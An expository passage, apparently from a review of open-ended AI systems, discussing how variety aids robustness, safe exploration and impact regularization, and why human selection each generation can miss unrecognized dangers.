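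Variety can also make a system more dependable. Wang and colleagues chose their walking task because a robot that knows many gaits can recover from damage by switching to one that relies on different feet. They also point out that safety training works against more styles of attack when it uses varied hostile prompts.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) suggests that open-ended searches that act in the world could borrow from reinforcement learning, which has long studied exploration. Safe exploration aims to keep a system away from dangerous actions while it learns, and impact regularization penalizes large side effects. The paper presents these methods as a hope and does not test them on open-ended systems.

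Sheth and colleagues conclude that open-ended systems need guidance that is continually updated. A person who makes selections in every generation provides this guidance, but can only reject dangers they recognize. Someone choosing the most promising of 15 research ideas might not notice that one of them would also help to make a weapon.
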